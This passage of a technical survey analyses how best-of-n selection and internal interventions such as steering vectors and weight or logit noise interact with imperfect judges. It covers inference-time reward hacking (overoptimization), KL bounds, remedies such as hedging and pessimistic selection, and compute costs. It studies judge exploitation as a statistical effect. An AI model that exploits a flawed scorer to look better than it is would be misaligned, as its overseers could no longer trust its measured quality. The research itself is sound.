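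Overoptimization also affects robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 75 short action sequences at a time from one fixed policy and used a simulator to choose among them. They ran 60 task cases ten times each and deliberately introduced errors into the simulator. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and to 4.5% with the accurate one. The errors thus removed almost half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations, but selection still helped on average.

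Some tasks did get worse. On a group of difficult tasks near people, safe completion fell from 41 of 50 episodes (82%) with 30 candidates to 35 (70%) with 75. This is weak evidence alone, because the sample is small and Khattar and colleagues picked the group because it showed the effect. In a more convincing test, they reused saved candidates and applied a rule that never picks an action the simulator predicts to be unsafe. Unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The simulator predicted that all of these actions were safe, so a rule based only on its predictions cannot remove these errors.

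### Why true quality rises and then falls

For one question, give each possible answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its judge score. A random candidate is equally likely to fall at any percentile. For the winner to be at u, one of the n candidates must be there and the other n − 1 must score lower, so the winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the winner's expected true quality is

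V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1

At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A judge that ranks ordinary answers well can therefore still fail at large n because of errors in that top 1%.

For example, if Q(u) = u − u²⁰, true quality rises with the judge's score up to the 85th percentile and then drops to zero at the top. The integral gives V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20), which is 0.45 for one candidate, 0.63 for four or five, 0.50 for 16 and 0.16 for 100.

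*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four possible patterns as n grows: true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. Its claim that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality is too strong. Suppose answers are correct only between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the judge's scores and between the 98th and 99th. The chance that the winner is correct rises to 33% at n = 3, falls to 16% at n = 16, rises again to 25% at n = 70 and then falls towards zero.

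In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that V(n) never has more turning points than Q(u), so if Q has one peak, V has at most one. A pool of interventions is more likely than a pool of sampled outputs to give Q more than one peak, because each intervention can place its good and bad answers at different percentiles. Stopping at the first drop in true quality could then miss a better pool size.

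The shape of the judge's errors determines whether Q turns down at the top. Gui and colleagues model the score as true quality plus an independent error:

- With normally distributed errors, true quality keeps rising with n.
- With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, it levels off above the average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common still, it eventually returns to the average of a random pick.

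A judge's errors can also depend on an answer's true quality. If they vary most for the worst answers, the answer the judge scores highest can be worse than one picked at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where this kind of error lowered the quality of the selected answer, the judge still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

Such falls were uncommon in their tests on real models. They scored 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B with four judges and found no statistically clear fall on GSM8K or MATH-500 when the judge received both the question and the answer. When one judge received only the answers on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. On public pools of 32 answers from other models, the failures were rare and all in code generation. These results suggest that overoptimization is limited to particular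 judges and tasks, at least for output sampling at these pool sizes.

### Why ordinary best-of-n is considered mild

The KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers, p, and the unmodified model, π₀, is

KL(p‖π₀) = E[log(p(y)/π₀(y))]

where the average is over selected answers y. It measures how much more likely selection makes those answers, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For ordinary best-of-n, the winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹ and a random candidate's has density 1. The average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over winners is log n + (n − 1)E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n. This gives

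KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if every answer has a different score and a negligible probability, and an upper bound otherwise. It gives 2.77 − 0.94, about 1.8 nats, at n = 16 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Repeated answers lower the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) replaces the formula with the average of log[(1 − (1 − π₀(y))ⁿ)/π₀(y)]. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, this average never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many candidates the judge compares.

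The same limit restrains the judge's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define ε as the judge's root-mean-square error on answers from the unmodified model. The average size of its error on selected answers is then at most

ε · √(E[p(y)/π₀(y)])

For ordinary best-of-n, the expected ratio is at most n²/(2n − 1). At n = 16 this bound is 8.3, so the average error on selected answers is at most 2.9 times ε.

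A mild method can still overoptimize if n is large enough. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n falls short of an ideal procedure by at most C/n + ε√n, ignoring constants and a logarithm. C measures how rare the ideal answers are under the unmodified model, and ε measures the judge's error. If the ideal procedure always answers correctly, C is 1 divided by the model's success rate. As n grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the judge's errors have more influence. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). In practice, C and ε are rarely known, and they differ between questions.

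### What changes in a mixed pool

Let π₁ to πₙ be the answer distributions that n interventions produce, and let q be their average. The selected answer can be y only if at least one candidate is y, so

p(y) ≤ π₁(y) + … + πₙ(y) = n · q(y)

Dividing by π₀(y), taking logarithms and averaging over selected answers gives

KL(p‖π₀) ≤ log n + E[log(q(y)/π₀(y))]

The second term is zero without interventions, because q then equals π₀, but n does not limit this term when interventions are used. The first step does not require independent candidates, so the bound also holds for methods such as SPREAD and STARS, whose runs depend on one another.

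Small shifts add up over a long answer. If the selected answers are 200 tokens long and each token is on average about 5% more likely under q than under π₀, the second term is about 200 × 0.05, or 10 nats. This is about the same as the total divergence of ordinary best-of-60,000, even if the steered pool has only two candidates. For fixed interventions, one can estimate the term by running each selected answer through the unmodified model and every modified one, with one forward pass per model, then averaging the modified models' probabilities for the whole answer and comparing that average with the answer's probability under π₀.

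A large divergence is a warning, because judges are usually trained and tested on answers close to those of the unmodified model, but it doesn't prove that the judge is wrong about the new answers. An intervention that translated every answer from English into French would produce a very large divergence, but a judge that grades French as well as English would be just as accurate. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence for a similar reason. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n but reached a higher peak in true quality.

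A small divergence does not guarantee safety either, because the location of the judge's errors matters as much as how far the method moves the output distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with a handful of possible outputs and two faulty scores. The first score overrates rare, poor outputs, and under best-of-n, true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as the pool grows. The second overrates an output that is already common, so selection lowers true quality from the start. The example also includes a limited shift of all the probabilities along one feature. With the first score, this shift cannot concentrate on the rare outputs, so it does much less damage than selection from a very large pool, and true quality ends at 0.60. With the second score, it can lower true quality to 0.04.

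The inequality p(y) ≤ n · q(y) also limits the divergence from q, rather than from π₀, to at most log n. If ε is the judge's error on the candidates that the interventions produce, its average error on selected answers is at most √n · ε, or 4ε at n = 16. Testing a judge on the mixed pool therefore gives much the same assurance as testing it on ordinary samples gives for ordinary best-of-n.

Interventions can improve the theoretical guarantee on hard problems. Suppose the unmodified model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and one of 16 interventions raises that to 30%. If each candidate uses an intervention chosen at random, its success rate is about 2%, and Huang and colleagues' C falls from 1,000 to about 51. The best guarantee possible for any selection method scales with ε√C, where ε is the judge's error, so that error could be more than four times as large on the mixed pool as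 on ordinary answers before the guarantee became worse.

### A worked example with 16 candidates

Suppose the judge's score is the sum of true quality and the judge's error, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations τ and s. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, so the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.766 × √(τ² + s²) above the mean. True quality accounts for a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of that lead, the same formula as for lucky scores on a selection set.

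An ordinary pool with τ = s = 1 has a top score of 2.50, and the winner's true quality is half of that, 1.25. Now let steering widen the spread of true quality to 1.2 and the judge's error to 2, and lower average quality by 0.1:

| Pool | Top judge score | True quality of that answer | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| steered | 4.02 | 0.99 | 2.02 |

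The steered pool contains better answers, and a perfect judge would find them. This judge scores the steered winner much higher than the sampled winner even though the steered winner is worse, so anyone who compared the two pools by judge score would choose the wrong one. The steered pool would give the better winner if the spread of the judge's error were below about 1.45.

True quality rises with n in both pools, so neither is overoptimized in the strict sense. At n = 100, true quality is 1.77 for ordinary samples and 1.45 for steered ones. It would fall as n grows only if the judge's errors had heavier tails or depended on true quality.

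A mixture of interventions can create that dependence even if the errors within each one are normal. Suppose half the candidates are ordinary answers with true quality 1 and judge errors with standard deviation 1. The other half were damaged by an intervention and have true quality 0 and judge errors with standard deviation 2. A random pick has an average true quality of 0.5. The average for the answer best-of-n selects is 0.67 with two candidates, 0.39 with 16 and 0.16 with 64, because the highest scores increasingly belong to damaged answers. Selecting from 16 ordinary answers would give 1, so the overoptimization here comes from adding the damaged candidates.

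### Remedies and how well they carry over

Most published remedies assume that every candidate comes from one unmodified model, and they limit how strongly selection depends on the judge's scores. A pool that also includes outputs produced with internal interventions needs a limit on the interventions too, and a judge that works on those outputs.

#### Fewer candidates and weaker interventions

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing n before true quality falls:

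1. Generate a large pool for each of a set of problems with known answers, and score every candidate with the judge.
2. On half of the problems, estimate the winner's true quality at each smaller pool size. If N candidates are sorted from lowest to highest score, the chance that the candidate in position i wins a random subset of n is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n).
3. Choose the pool size with the highest true quality, and check it on the other half.

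Gui and colleagues use a version of this check as an audit. They limit n only if the highest-scoring answers in the first half of the data are worse than average. This reliably indicated where a limit would help. The audit cannot justify a pool larger than the one tested, because an error confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

This remedy also applies to interventions if each smaller pool keeps the same mix of them. However, reducing n shrinks only the log n term of the divergence, and the experimenter has to weaken the interventions to shrink the other term. At small strengths, a steered model's divergence from the unmodified one grows roughly with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The best combination of n and strength may differ from the values found by tuning each one alone.

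#### Soft selection and hedging

Best-of-n always returns the top candidate. Soft best-of-n picks at random instead, giving candidate i a probability proportional to exp(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is its judge score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues call such moderation hedging, and describe an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the right amount:

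1. Collect judge scores and true quality for a set of answers.
2. Convert the judge scores to percentiles.
3. Find the setting at which a slightly stronger preference for high scores stops raising true quality. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the selected answers.

HedgeTune can also tune n, or the average pool size in Best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one to get the number of candidates, and returns the highest-scoring answer. When scores are expressed as percentiles, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. It has one setting, while soft best-of-n has two.

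Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a judge that was wrong only about the top-scoring answers. When the judge was wrong about the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test with small trained judges, tuned soft selection kept true quality at its peak in the runs where quality later fell under best-of-n. Some judges were so poor that the best λ was zero.

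The benefit was smaller on robots. With 75 candidates, the best of four soft settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% for the third. No single setting was best throughout. Khattar and colleagues compared the settings on the same cases they report, so these gains are probably slightly too high.

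Soft selection only partly carries over to internal interventions. With ordinary samples, λ = 0 returns a typical answer from the unmodified model, but in a mixed pool it returns a random intervened answer, which may be worse. A safer design uses soft selection among the intervened candidates, keeps an ordinary answer as a fallback, and uses an intervened answer only if its score advantage has been confirmed on labelled problems.

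#### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic selection reduces the influence of scores that may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate a weight of max(0, (s − t)/c), where s is its score, c controls caution and t makes the average weight 1. It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight. Because the weights increase only linearly with the score, no answer can become many times more likely than it was before selection, and the method's guarantee does not worsen as n grows.

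With 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four judges, ordinary best-of-n lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest judges, the two methods were within a point. Huang and colleagues tuned the caution setting for each task but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, so using fewer answers might have closed much of the gap.

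Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise each unfamiliar answer directly. They train a small network to reproduce some of the judge's hidden states on typical answers from the unmodified model. On an unusual answer the network's prediction is less accurate, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the judge's score. They trained the network only on GSM8K and sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best pool size and then at 512:

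| Benchmark | Judge alone | Judge with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. On two of the three benchmarks, choosing the answer by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the judge. The judge was therefore close to useless on those two, and a better judge might have helped more than the penalty did.

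This remedy works poorly for interventions if the network learns only from ordinary answers, because the penalty would then count against the rare correct answers that interventions are meant to find as well as the broken ones. Training the network on usable answers from every intervention would reduce the problem, since the penalty would then apply to answers that are unusual for the whole pool.

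#### Calibrating each intervention

The same judge score can mean different things under different interventions. An experimenter can correct for this with labelled examples:

1. For each intervention, and for the unmodified model, collect answers with known quality and score them with the judge.
2. Fit a separate curve for each, giving the average true quality at each score.
3. On a new question, convert every candidate's score with the curve for its intervention, and pick the highest result.

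In the Gaussian example, the expected true quality of an answer with score S is 0.5S if the answer is ordinary and −0.1 + 0.265(S + 0.1) if it is steered. Calibration therefore lowers the ordinary winner's score from 2.50 to 1.25 and the steered winner's from 4.02 to 0.99, which reverses the judge's choice. If each intervention has only a few labels, a calibration curve shared by similar interventions is safer, because a separate curve fitted to ten answers would add its own errors.

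Calibration can also set the weight of each selector when several are combined. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) use 200 labelled GSM8K problems to learn weights for the log-probabilities that four language models give an answer. When the weak Gemma-3-1B model generated the candidates, its own log-probability received a weight near zero, and that of the much stronger Phi-3.5-mini received the largest. Selection with the learned weights usually beat best-of-n with any one of the four models.

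Their method subtracts each answer's log-probability under the model that generated it, because more probable answers are already more common in the pool. The equivalent correction for randomly chosen interventions would multiply each candidate's selection weight by π₀(y)/q(y). But applying this correction in full makes the pool resemble one from the unmodified model, which removes most of the benefit of intervening.

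Khattar and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about using one calibration for many tasks. They refitted the balance between the safety and progress scores for each kind of simulator error. On the difficult tasks near people, safe completion at 75 candidates rose to 86%. Across all 57 held-out cases with the same kind of error, it rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With another kind of error, both safety and completion got worse.

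#### Training the judge on intervened answers

Calibration can only adjust the meaning of a score. If a judge gives good and bad answers the same score under one intervention, it needs training examples from that intervention, as LatentRM had from runs with dropout. The training set should also include ordinary answers, so that the judge can compare them with answers produced under the intervention.

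This remedy best fits the theory because it lowers the judge's error on q, the distribution that supplies the candidates. It is also the most expensive, and a new intervention may require new labels. Steering can weaken a model's safety training, so the examples should also include harmful answers that the unmodified model would normally refuse to give. If high-scoring answers are still wrong, the experimenter can label some of them, retrain the judge, and test it on new problems.

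### The missing experiment

No published study appears to plot both judge score and true quality against n for a pool of internal interventions. Among the nearest results, Liu and colleagues' Fractional Reasoning improved best-of-n accuracy, but at a fixed pool size. You et al. varied n for COCONUT with dropout, and accuracy rose slightly between 4 and 16 candidates, but it could still fall in a larger pool. They didn't report how the judge's score changed.

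A direct test would need no new methods:

1. Take about 1,000 problems with an exact checker, and a judge trained only on answers from the unmodified model.
2. For each problem, generate 256 ordinary answers at a well-tuned temperature and 16 answers from each of 16 interventions. As a control, generate a third pool of the same size with 16 fixed random logit biases.
3. Score every answer with the judge, and mark it right or wrong with the checker.
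4. For pool sizes from 16 to 256, plot the winner's average judge score and accuracy. Every smaller pool should contain equal numbers from each intervention or logit bias.
5. Repeat the scoring with a second judge of the same size, trained on the same number of labels but with answers from all three pools. Use separate problems for training and testing.

If accuracy in the steered pool peaks early with the first judge but keeps rising with the second, unfamiliar answers probably caused the early peak. If all three pools peak at similar sizes with both judges, the judges have a more general flaw. If the steered and logit-bias pools behave alike, the change inside the model is not responsible. The study should be large enough to detect a moderate drop. On 500 problems with 256 answers each, Gui and colleagues measured their clearest drop at 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 9.

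## Counting the cost at equal budgets

Two pools of the same size can differ greatly in cost, because an intervention may need a long search before its first use and extra computation on every question. For Q questions with n candidates each,

total cost = S + Q · n · [G(1 + o) + J]

where S is the one-off search for interventions, G is the cost of generating one ordinary answer, o is the fraction that the intervention adds to it, and J is the cost of one judge call. Setting G to 1 expresses every cost in ordinary answers. The cost per question is then S/Q + n(1 + o + J), so the search matters less as the number of questions grows.

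| Pool | Search before first use | Extra cost per answer | Candidates share the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| output sampling | temperature only | none | yes |
| fixed steering vectors | vector, layer and strength | close to none | only if steering starts after the prompt |
| SPREAD | layer and strength | up to four pauses | yes |
| STARS | layer and strength | 2% to 66% | yes |
| noise or dropout in hidden states | layer and strength | close to none | only if the noise starts after the prompt |
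| weight noise, N = 5,000 | 1,000,000 answers | separate weights for each candidate | no |
| logit noise, N = 1,000 | 200,000 answers | close to none | yes |

Fractional Reasoning writes longer answers at higher strengths, so 20 steered answers can use a larger token budget than 20 ordinary ones. A tight length limit is a poor way to equalize the budgets because it can cut off many answers before they finish. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with several limits. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of the answers and accuracy was 51.55%. At 512 tokens, it cut off 3.0% and accuracy was 92.04%. It is fairer to let all the answers finish and count the tokens used by each method.

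### What steering adds to each answer

Adding a fixed vector takes almost no arithmetic. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calculates that one addition at one layer of Llama2-7B accounts for about 0.00003% of the work per token. A 100-token steering instruction in front of a 20-token prompt would account for 84% of the work on the prompt, but only 0.4% of the work on each generated token.

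*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 60.88 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.3-70B on four H100 GPUs, and steering changed this by no more than measurement noise. The test generated one answer at a time, so it does not measure how steering affects speed in large batches.

Steering adds more overhead when the vector depends on the input. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) compares two such methods on Gemma models. HyperSteer uses a second network to produce one vector per prompt, with an overhead of more than 3× on prompt processing and none afterwards. FLAS recomputes its steering for each new token, which slows down the whole answer.

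STARS also computes new vectors at every token, and for the whole pool at once. Zhu and colleagues timed it on a 24 GB RTX A5000 GPU, with 20 candidates for software tests and four for scientific ideas:

| Task | Model | Sampling, seconds per question | STARS, seconds per question | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| software tests | Gemma-1.1-2B | 4.53 | 4.63 | 2% |
| software tests | Qwen3-1.7B | 9.01 | 9.97 | 11% |
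| scientific ideas | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.02 | 5.01 | 66% |
| scientific ideas | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.21 | 4.33 | 3% |

They call the burden negligible, which is fair for three of the four models. If time grew in proportion to pool size, ordinary sampling on Qwen2.5-3B could have produced six ideas in the time STARS took to produce four. The times are per question, so they also include the effect of any change in answer length.

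Most of these delays probably come from waiting for many small operations to finish one after another, since STARS adds little arithmetic. For 20 runs and hidden states with 1,536 entries, its most computationally demanding step takes about 0.2 billion operations per token, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about 60 billion to produce the next token in all 20 runs. The one-step shortcut takes about 3% of the time of a full search. On Qwen3-1.7B, the shortcut added about one second per question, and a full search would have added about half a minute.

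SPREAD pauses at only four points in an answer. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues timed its solver on artificial hidden states. At the largest size they tested, 32 runs with 16,384 entries, each solution took under 1.8 seconds on average, so all four pauses together would add about seven seconds at most. Generating 2,048 tokens takes about two minutes at the speed measured for Llama-3.3-70B, so the pauses would add less than 6%.

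Both methods also need all the runs in a pool to advance together, so neither can stop early. With an exact checker, ordinary sampling can generate one answer at a time and stop at the first correct one. On a problem the model solves half the time, this takes two answers on average instead of eight.

### Paying for the search

Building a steering vector usually takes little compute. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes of preparation and no additional GPU memory. Tuning can take far more. Testing 28 layers at eight strengths, with 16 answers to each of 100 problems, requires 358,400 answers, compared with 8,000 for testing five temperatures in the same way.

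Weight noise needs an even larger search. RandOpt scores 5,000 perturbed models on 200 examples each, so it generates a million answers before it answers any new question. That is enough for a 50-sample vote on 20,000 questions. Logit noise with 1,000 perturbations takes 200,000 answers, and the Bayesian search by Cendra and colleagues, with 200 trials, takes 40,000.

The search is fast if enough GPUs are available, because every perturbed model can run at the same time. Gan and Isola scored 2,000 of them in 3.2 minutes on 200 GPUs. That is about 11 GPU-hours, and 5,000 models would take about 27 GPU-hours at the same rate.

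A search pays for itself if the selected pool needs fewer answers per question to reach the same accuracy. If ordinary sampling needs n₀ answers and the selected pool needs n₁, with no judge and no overhead, the search pays back after

Q = S / (n₀ − n₁)

questions. If ten selected members did as well as 50 ordinary samples, weight noise would pay back after 25,000 questions and logit noise after 5,000. But RandOpt votes over 50 models, the same number as the plain vote it competes with. Where the two are equally accurate, n₀ − n₁ is zero and the search never pays back.

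Sometimes a plain vote cannot reach the same accuracy, and the search can then be measured by how many answers it uses per additional correct answer. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, for example, weight noise beat the best plain vote that Dufour and colleagues found by 3.1 points, and logit noise beat it by 3.2. The search used 400,000 answers for weight noise and 200,000 for logit noise. Spread over 100,000 questions, that is about 130 search answers per additional correct answer for weight noise and 63 for logit noise. Over 1,000 questions, it is about 13,000 for weight noise and 6,250 for logit noise.

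### Replacing fifty answers with one

A search is easier to justify if it produces a single model that answers each question once. Gan and Isola produced such a model by distillation, which trains one model on the answers of others. The 50 best perturbed models wrote 25,000 answers to 500 training questions, and Gan and Isola fine-tuned the original model on the answers to questions that the models usually got wrong. On GSM8K, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.9% with one answer per question, compared with 76.4% for the vote over 50 perturbed models. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 84.3% and 87.1%.

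They estimate that distillation takes about 2% as much compute as the search, although its 25,000 answers alone are 2.5% of the search's one million. Search and distillation together use about 1.03 million answers. Saving 49 answers per question makes up for that after about 21,000 questions, if the small loss of accuracy is acceptable.

The search may be unnecessary even for distillation. In Dufour and colleagues' tests, a vote over 50 ordinary samples scored 79.2% and 88.5% with the same two models, so ordinary samples might be equally good training data. Generating 25,000 of them would take about as much compute as the distilled model would save over 500 questions, not counting the fine-tuning. A fair test of RandOpt with distillation would include a model trained on ordinary samples.

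Another way to get a single model is to combine the perturbations themselves. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, describe a method called CoRP that does this in three steps:

1. Score 500 perturbations, keep the best, and average them, with more weight on higher scores.
2. Average them again with weights proportional to exp(βr + γa − δd), where r is a perturbation's score, a is how closely it points in the direction of the first average, and d is how much of it lies outside that direction. The last two are on a standardised scale, and β, γ and δ set how much each term counts.
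3. Use the result only if it also improves accuracy on examples that played no part in building it.

Across five models and five tasks, CoRP raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points with one answer per question, which is 56% of the gain from RandOpt's 50-model vote. Countdown accounts for more than half of the improvement, and the average gain on the other four tasks is 4.8 points. Distillation was more accurate than CoRP on GSM8K for both Qwen models that Gan and Isola distilled, where CoRP scored 70.1% and 82.3%. But CoRP's search takes much less compute. It generates about 100,000 answers if each perturbation is scored on 200 examples, plus those needed for the checks in step 3.

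### Sharing the work on the prompt

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes how a model answers in two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt and stores the results in a KV cache, which later tokens use to attend to earlier ones. It then generates one token at a time, reading the cache at each step. Ordinary samples come from the same model and prompt, so they can all share one copy of the prompt's cache.

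For a 4,000-token prompt and 16 answers of 500 tokens, the model processes 4,000 + 16 × 500 = 12,000 tokens if all candidates share one pass over the prompt. If each candidate needs its own pass, the model processes 16 × 4,500 = 72,000 tokens.

The difference in GPU time is less than sixfold, because a GPU processes many prompt tokens at once and so spends less time on each than on a generated token. If a prompt token takes a fifth as much time, the totals are equivalent to 8,800 and 20,800 generated tokens, a ratio of 2.4. The difference in cache memory is the full sixfold, since the cache has to hold 72,000 tokens instead of 12,000. As *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) explains, larger batches generally raise total output but need cache memory for each request, so separate prompt caches leave room for fewer answers at a time.

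Candidates made by changing the weights can't share one pass over the prompt, because each modified model computes different results for it. Changing the hidden states prevents sharing only if the change applies to the prompt. Fractional Reasoning steers every token, including the prompt's, so each steering strength needs its own pass. SPREAD first steers after 100 generated tokens, STARS steers during generation, and logit noise doesn't affect the prompt's cache, so candidates from all three can share the pass.

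Candidates can share some computation even when steering applies to the prompt. If the vector enters after layer 20 of 28, the first 20 layers give the same results for every candidate, and only the last eight need separate passes. In the example, this reduces prompt processing from the equivalent of 64,000 tokens to about 21,000, provided the software can store the results of a partial pass. If the 4,000 tokens are standing instructions that come before every question, the operator can process them once for each intervention and keep all 16 caches, which uses more memory but avoids repeating the computation.

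A judge that reads text can process the question once and reuse that work for every candidate, whether the candidates came from interventions or sampling. A judge of the same size as the generator reads 12,000 tokens to score the 16 answers. Each token read counts as a fifth of a generated token, so scoring is equivalent to generating 2,400 tokens, or about a quarter of the compute needed to generate the ordinary pool.

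### Batching and serving software

Generating many answers together is efficient because the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once per step and uses them for every answer in the batch. Steering vectors preserve this advantage because they are small. Sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers total 65,536 numbers, which is negligible compared with billions of weights.

If each candidate has separate weights, running the candidates for one question together loses the advantage of batching, because the GPU has to read a different model for each. Fifty copies of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would fill 700 GB. Zhang and colleagues store only the random seed for each perturbation and can rebuild the weights from it. For a large offline job, an operator can load one perturbed model, run it on every question, and then load the next, so each model works on full batches. Running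 the models in turn would make a user who needs a single reply wait for all 50 to finish.

Low-rank adapters, the kind of weight change that LoRA trains, lie between these cases. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. The candidates can share the main weights, so sixteen adapters add only about 6% to the data the GPU has to read. RandOpt's noise does not fit this form, because it changes every weight independently.

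Serving software also affects how much GPU time each answer takes. Programs such as vLLM can use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the running batch between steps (*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*), so new requests can replace answers that finish early. An intervention that works only in software that runs one answer at a time loses the benefit of batching, which could add more GPU time than the steering itself.

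Research code often steers through hooks, which are functions that run after a chosen layer. Fast serving programs prepare the model's operations in advance, so adding a hook may require changing the program itself. A single fixed vector can avoid this, because using it at every token adds a constant to the layer's output. The operator can save that constant in the model if the model's design has a place for it. This does not work for the rescaling in Fractional Reasoning or for vectors that change during an answer.

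Changing the serving program can also change accuracy. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. An experimenter who runs the steered pool in one program and the ordinary pool in another could mistake a difference between the programs for an effect of steering.

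All internal interventions require access to the hidden states or weights, which a text-only interface does not provide. Logit noise needs less access, but it still has to adjust the logit of every token in the vocabulary. This restriction matters when the best available model is closed. On a problem that an open model solves 20% of the time and a closed one 30%, eight ordinary samples give 83% coverage with the open model and 94% with the closed one. An intervention on the open model has to make up for that gap as well as the compute it uses.

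### Spending one budget in three ways

Suppose a team has 20,000 questions and enough compute to generate 20 ordinary answers for each. It currently draws eight samples per question and scores each with a judge that uses a quarter as much compute as an answer, so it uses the equivalent of 8 × 1.25 = 10 answers per question. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The team returns a random accepted answer, or a random candidate if the judge accepts none. Each sample has a 30% chance of being correct on 12,000 of the questions and no chance on the other 8,000.

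The team can spend the other half of the budget in three ways:

- **More samples.** Sixteen candidates with the same judge cost 16 × 1.25 = 20.
- **A better judge.** Eight candidates with a judge that costs 1.5 answers per call cost 8 × 2.5 = 20. This judge accepts only 2% of wrong answers.
- **An intervention pool.** A search of 200,000 answers costs 10 per question, which leaves enough for eight candidates with the old judge. The search finds an intervention that solves 2,000 of the hopeless questions 30% of the time but lowers success on the 12,000 others from 30% to 20%. Each candidate has a 50% chance of using it.

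| Choice | Correct on the 12,000 | Correct on the 2,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| current pool | 9,206 | 0 | 9,206 |
| more samples | 9,518 | 0 | 9,518 |
| better judge | 10,655 | 0 | 10,655 |
| intervention pool | 8,506 | 1,064 | 9,570 |

The better judge improves results far more than the intervention pool does, although it doesn't help with any of the hopeless questions. The current pool already contains a correct answer to 94% of the 12,000 questions, but the old judge often fails to pick it. The intervention pool gains 1,064 correct answers on the hopeless questions but loses 700 on the others.

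If an exact checker is available and uses none of the budget, the order changes. The whole budget then covers 20 ordinary samples per question, which solve 11,990 questions, and no number of samples could solve more than 12,000. The intervention pool has ten candidates per question after the search and solves 12,930. At the same budget per question, however, the intervention pool solves more only when there are at least about 17,000 questions, and with fewer than 10,000 the budget would not cover the search.
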